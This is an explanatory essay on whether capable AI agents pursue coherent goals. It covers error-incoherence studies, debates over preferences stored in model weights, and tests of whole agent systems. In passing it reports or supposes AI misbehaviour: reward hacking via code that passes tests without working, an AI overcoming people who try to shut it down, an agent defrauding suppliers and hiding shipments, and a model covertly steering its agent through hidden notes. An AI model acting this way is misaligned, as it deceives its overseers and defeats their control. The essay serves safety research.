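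This argument assumes that the AI is coherent as well as capable. An AI whose goals changed from day to day would undo much of its own work. People would also probably notice its odd behaviour early, whereas a coherent AI with the wrong goal might cooperate until it was strong enough to stop cooperating.

Human behavior is a reason to doubt the assumption that capable minds are coherent. People are more capable than any other animal, yet they put off saving and abandon their resolutions. But they also run companies that outlast their founders, with the help of plans, records and contracts. A capable mind can therefore be incoherent and still achieve a great deal when it has good supports.

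### From a survey to an experiment

In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein made an early attempt to test the assumption by asking scientists to rank 60 entities by intelligence or coherence. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models, the entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. Sohl-Dickstein called this the hot mess theory, which holds that smarter agents tend to behave in more inconsistent and self-defeating ways. But the rankings may partly reflect what the raters could understand. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that a crow may be just as coherent as a sea anemone and seem less so only because its plans are harder for us to follow.

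Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the theory on AI models, with Sohl-Dickstein as a co-author. They gave each model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance as a share of total error. A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 0, and one whose error comes entirely from variance scores 1.

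Suppose a model writes a piece of code 30 times, and software scores each attempt 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If a share m of the attempts pass, the model's error is 1 − m, its bias² is (1 − m)² and its variance is m(1 − m).

| Passes in 30 attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 27 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

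For coding tests, this share is the chance that a test the model has failed would pass on a fresh attempt. A model that deliberately sabotaged one feature would keep failing the same test, so its share would be low. The model in the last row is the best of the three but has the highest error-incoherence, because the measure depends on the kind of mistakes a model makes, not the number.

Hägele and colleagues tested models from the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software problems, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. On all of these tasks, the models' errors were less consistent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

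On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they were equally or slightly less consistent, though this trend was noisy.

The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks grew from about 47,000 weights to 5 million, bias fell much faster than variance, which means they improved more at learning where to go than at getting there reliably.

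Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained the AI to have. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

They make an important exception for badly chosen training goals. A model's bias includes both its departure from its training goal and the gap between that goal and what the developers wanted. Better models should have less variance and depart less from their training goal, but learning the wrong goal more accurately will not close that gap. If developers reward an agent for passing tests when they want working software, a very good agent may consistently produce code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

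A harness can also change how much of a model's error comes from bias and how much from variance. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. If bias² and variance both start at 0.1, averaging ten answers cuts variance to 0.01 and its share of the error from 50 to 9 per cent. MAKER's voting on the Towers of Hanoi used repetition in a similar way. But an agent that has already sent an email or spent money can't undo the action and average over ten attempts.

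### Objections to the measure

Critics on LessWrong objected that error-incoherence has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. A superhuman model that made very few mistakes, nearly all of them inconsistent, would count as a hot mess, though it might be able to carry out a dangerous plan. Good poker players also vary their play on purpose, so differences between attempts don't always indicate confusion.

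The researchers accepted part of this criticism and revised their wording to make clear that they had studied only whether errors repeat across attempts. But one of them argued that the measure was still relevant because AI companies work hard to reduce total error and make no comparable effort to change its mix of bias and variance. If the errors of powerful models are mostly inconsistent, the unintended goals they pursue should also differ from one run to the next. That would be somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the trend continuing in models far more capable than those studied.

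Another objection is that difficulty could explain the main result, since models reason for longer on harder questions and might make more inconsistent errors on them. Hägele and colleagues therefore divided the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was about the same in both, but errors in the longer half were more inconsistent.

A critic replied that this still doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A question may have one wrong answer that a short argument can support and several others that need a long argument. Longer attempts would then produce a wider range of mistakes whichever model was answering. A model may also reason for longer because it is already unsure. The association between long reasoning and inconsistency is good evidence that errors on long tasks tend to be inconsistent, but weak evidence that shorter reasoning would make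 them more consistent.

The measure also compares separate runs, so it can't show whether an agent is coherent within a run. If an agent adopted a different wrong goal in each of 30 runs and pursued it steadily for a month, its errors would be mostly variance, yet it would be coherently misaligned in every run. Supports can make this kind of misalignment more likely by preserving a chance mistake, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's false accusation against its supplier in Vending-Bench. The coding agents in the hot-mess study ran in a bare loop without memory files, so the results are little guide to how an agent behaves when it can record a mistake and keep building on it.

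### Minds or tasks

In a 2025 LessWrong discussion, the writer 1a3orn doubted that training an AI to be capable would also make it coherent. People who want more influence earn money, take courses and make powerful friends, while people who want to resolve their conflicting desires might go on a long walk and think about what they have really wanted over the years. Doing one often leaves less time for the other. 1a3orn added that both people and language models first learn a tangle of habits from others, long before they can reflect on them, and that these habits are very hard to untangle later.

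Thane Ruthenis replied, "Coherency isn't demanded by minds, it's demanded by tasks." A complicated task may require thousands of actions over a long time, and whatever carries it out has to keep aiming those actions at the same result. AI companies are trying to build systems that can finish longer tasks, so on this view they are also trying to build more coherent ones.

1a3orn largely agreed, and had already suggested that a process might become coherent even if the model's weights did not. But 1a3orn still disputed Ruthenis's further claim that a highly capable mind would make itself coherent because the parts that plan ahead would gain control over the rest. 1a3orn replied that data and surroundings usually shape a mind more than its own long-term plans do. Ruthenis's main argument doesn't depend on this further claim, because a task can require a system to be coherent without requiring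 any one part of it to be.

MAKER shows how this can happen. Each call to the model proposed only a single move, but the whole system kept working towards the same goal until it solved the puzzle.

Another participant in the discussion tried to show that minds do make themselves more coherent. They had been browsing Twitter in bed at midnight, which seemed stupid to them at any other time of day, so they began leaving their phone outside the bedroom. This probably worked, but the phone would presumably be just as tempting if someone put it back beside the bed. The example is better evidence that a person and their surroundings together can be more coherent than the person alone.

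The AI safety researcher Nate Soares thinks that an AI's ability to complete long tasks and its tendency to act as if it wants something are more or less the same fact. Long projects keep running into obstacles, and an AI can finish one only if it returns to the same target after each obstacle. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples.

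Soares adds that the target need not be the one the developers trained for. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but it gave them a desire for sex, food and friendship rather than for descendants themselves, and people later invented contraception. An AI could likewise learn to overcome obstacles in pursuit of something its developers never intended, and those obstacles would include anyone who tried to shut it down.

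Anthropic's app-building harness partly fits this description of wanting, since later sessions can return to a failed feature until it passes. But the target is in the feature list, and with a different list the agent would probably work just as steadily on a different app. Soares deliberately leaves what goes on inside the AI out of his definition, so it doesn't distinguish a goal in a file from a goal in the weights, though a goal in a file is much easier to change.

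Even a system that pursues its task stubbornly may have no goals once the task is finished. 1a3orn argues that current models mostly try to follow the instructions in front of them, since they don't seek more tasks as someone who loved completing tasks would. Another participant disagreed, citing experiments in which OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet seemed to act on preferences beyond the current task. The danger is greater if models bring such preferences to every task, so it matters whether their weights contain stable preferences.

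### Stable preferences in the weights

*Utility Engineering* offers the best-known evidence that large AI models have coherent preferences. Its researchers asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes. The largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent.

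The researchers could also predict a model's preferences from its internal activity while it processed a description of an outcome. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models' answers matched their highest-ranked option just over 60 per cent of the time. Larger models also gave answers that were less accepting of future changes to their preferences. These findings fit the idea that a model has a single set of values across situations.

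Some of the values looked alarming. GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But a critic pointed out that asking which state of the world the model prefers, as the question did, is like asking which piece of news is better. News that doctors have saved an American from malaria is partly bad, because it suggests that malaria may be spreading in the United States. When the critic reworded the question, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. One of the original researchers replied that they had intended to compare states of the world, but agreed that the models don't have one set of values for all contexts. Letting a model reason before answering also made it value lives in different countries more equally.

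A model may also have several sets of preferences. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open models to compare jokes, city populations and the half-lives of atoms, and to choose which of two people a runaway car should kill. In the car dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

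If a model's choices follow a single ranking with random slips, and it picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 60 per cent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. Chawla and colleagues found larger violations of this rule than noise would produce, so random slips around a single ranking can't explain the pattern.

A mixture of consistent rankings can produce such violations. Suppose a model answers a third of the time from each of these:

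- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

It will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Each ranking makes sense, but together they form a cycle. Voters can produce the same cycle in an election.

A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking, but one ranking was enough in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for every task except jokes. The violations appeared across all the models and tasks, so a mixture can't be the whole explanation. The much lower rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering* may come partly from its more varied outcomes, because a model is less likely to contradict itself about options that differ greatly in value.

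A consistent preference also need not affect the work a model produces. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences: a single ranking correctly predicted 94 per cent of choices it had not been fitted to. They then set writing tasks, such as essays and grant proposals, and told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. AI judges compared pairs of texts without knowing which outcome was at stake.

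| What differed between the two texts | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A direct appeal to make an effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance, so the models did not work harder for outcomes they said they preferred. They could improve their work when asked, and they did worse when success would fund something harmful. An aversion to harm can therefore affect a model's work even when its ranking of other outcomes does not.

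The experiment still doesn't rule out dangerous goals in the weights. The rewards were imaginary, and a model may not have believed in them. A model could also act on its preference only by writing a better text, whereas an agent with access to a company's accounts would have many ways to act. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work in which models' preferences did match the advice they gave about donations. Current models seem to have some stable preferences, but there is little evidence that these amount to a goal they would pursue through a long and difficult project without outside direction.

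### Testing the whole system

If much of an agent's coherence comes from its harness, a safety test of the model alone can miss the danger posed by the two together. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents on 12 tasks that involved running a business consultancy or building software. The teams were better at achieving business goals but worse at following ethical standards.

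The transcripts suggest that dividing the work was partly responsible. Agents working on a narrow problem overlooked ethical limits that applied to the whole project. For example, an agent asked only to write a persuasive advertisement might never consider whether the product is safe to sell. Agents that behaved well also failed to correct those that didn't. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, suggested in 2023 that organisations might be more coherent than the people in them. These teams were more effective than single agents, but not better behaved.

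A system's success rate is also a poor guide to its safety. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested agents on simulated office work and found that giving them the instructions and context they needed affected success far more than the choice among the top five models. With full support in one harness, Claude Opus completed 63 per cent of tasks and took unsafe actions in 23 per cent, while GPT-5.4 completed 53 per cent and took unsafe actions in 7 per cent. *ClawsBench* also traced an unusually high rate of unsafe actions in Google's command-line harness to the design of its safety checks, a fault that testing the model alone could not have revealed.

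Other research supports this. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a 750-task study of agents in physical settings, which found that the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) warns that a model's answers about what it would do may not match what it does as an agent. Training the model inside a harness could help, but it may still misbehave in a different one. A company that changes its harness should therefore repeat its safety tests, even if the model stays the same.

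Replacing a misaligned model may not be enough either, because the new model may adopt the old one's aims, as several did in the trading simulation. If a company finds that an agent has been defrauding suppliers and switches to a better model, it should also check the agent's notes for anything like Grok 4.7's policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

### Goals that people can read

A clear advantage of keeping an agent's goal in a file is that people can read it. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this makes agents built around language models safer than many people expect. Such an agent stores its goals and plans in ordinary language and acts as though it has matching beliefs and desires. Its owner can therefore state a goal directly, instead of hoping that the right one will emerge from training, and can predict the agent's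 behaviour much as we predict other people's.

Editing a file is also much easier than changing a model's weights. Someone who finds the wrong goal in a task list can correct it in a minute. *Utility Engineering* shifted a model's preferences towards those of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, but this required intervening on the model itself.

The model might still have a goal of its own and use the agent to pursue it. In an online discussion of their paper, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that this would be difficult, because the model retains nothing after each call. It would have to plan how to manipulate the agent and then store the plan somewhere it could find in later calls but people could not.

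This is a good argument against a plan that one call invents, but it is weaker if the goal is in the weights, because every call uses the same weights and could arrive at the same plan without a hidden note. Two employees who both dislike their manager can each work slowly without discussing it. The evidence on stable preferences therefore matters for this argument too, even when most of a system's coherence comes from its files.

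A written plan may also fail to show what drives an agent's behaviour. In the trading simulation, anyone who read only the drifting agents' instructions would have predicted their trades incorrectly. One way to test whether a file affects an agent's behaviour is to change the file and see whether the agent acts differently, much as Menon and colleagues did when they switched the goal in the system prompt.

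Developers have begun training models to do some of what harnesses used to do, such as staying on task through a long session. If planning moves from files into the weights, people will have less of the agent to read and edit. Even a model that still writes plans may come to rely on them less, so correcting a plan may no longer change its behaviour much.

### How inconsistent parts can do consistent harm

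An incoherent AI can become more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Sohl-Dickstein notes that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If total capability rises tenfold while that share falls from 80 to 30 per cent, effective capability still nearly quadruples. Incoherence therefore protects people only if it grows fast enough to cancel the gains in capability.

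A harness can also turn a model's random mistakes into reliable ones. Suppose a company wants working software, but its harness accepts any program that passes a set of tests. On each attempt, the model has a 5 per cent chance of stumbling on a trick that passes the tests without doing the work, and otherwise it fails. A single attempt will usually be an honest failure. If the harness keeps trying up to 50 times and accepts the first program that passes, the chance that it ends up with the trick is

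1 − 0.95^50 = 0.92

or 92 per cent. The model has no stable wish to cheat, and most of its errors are inconsistent, but the system will cheat almost every time. A harness that took a vote among the attempts would probably reject the trick, because it would be rare. Both harnesses use repetition, but the first selects for whatever passes the tests, so its owner needs to find the flaw in the tests as well as any flaw in the model.
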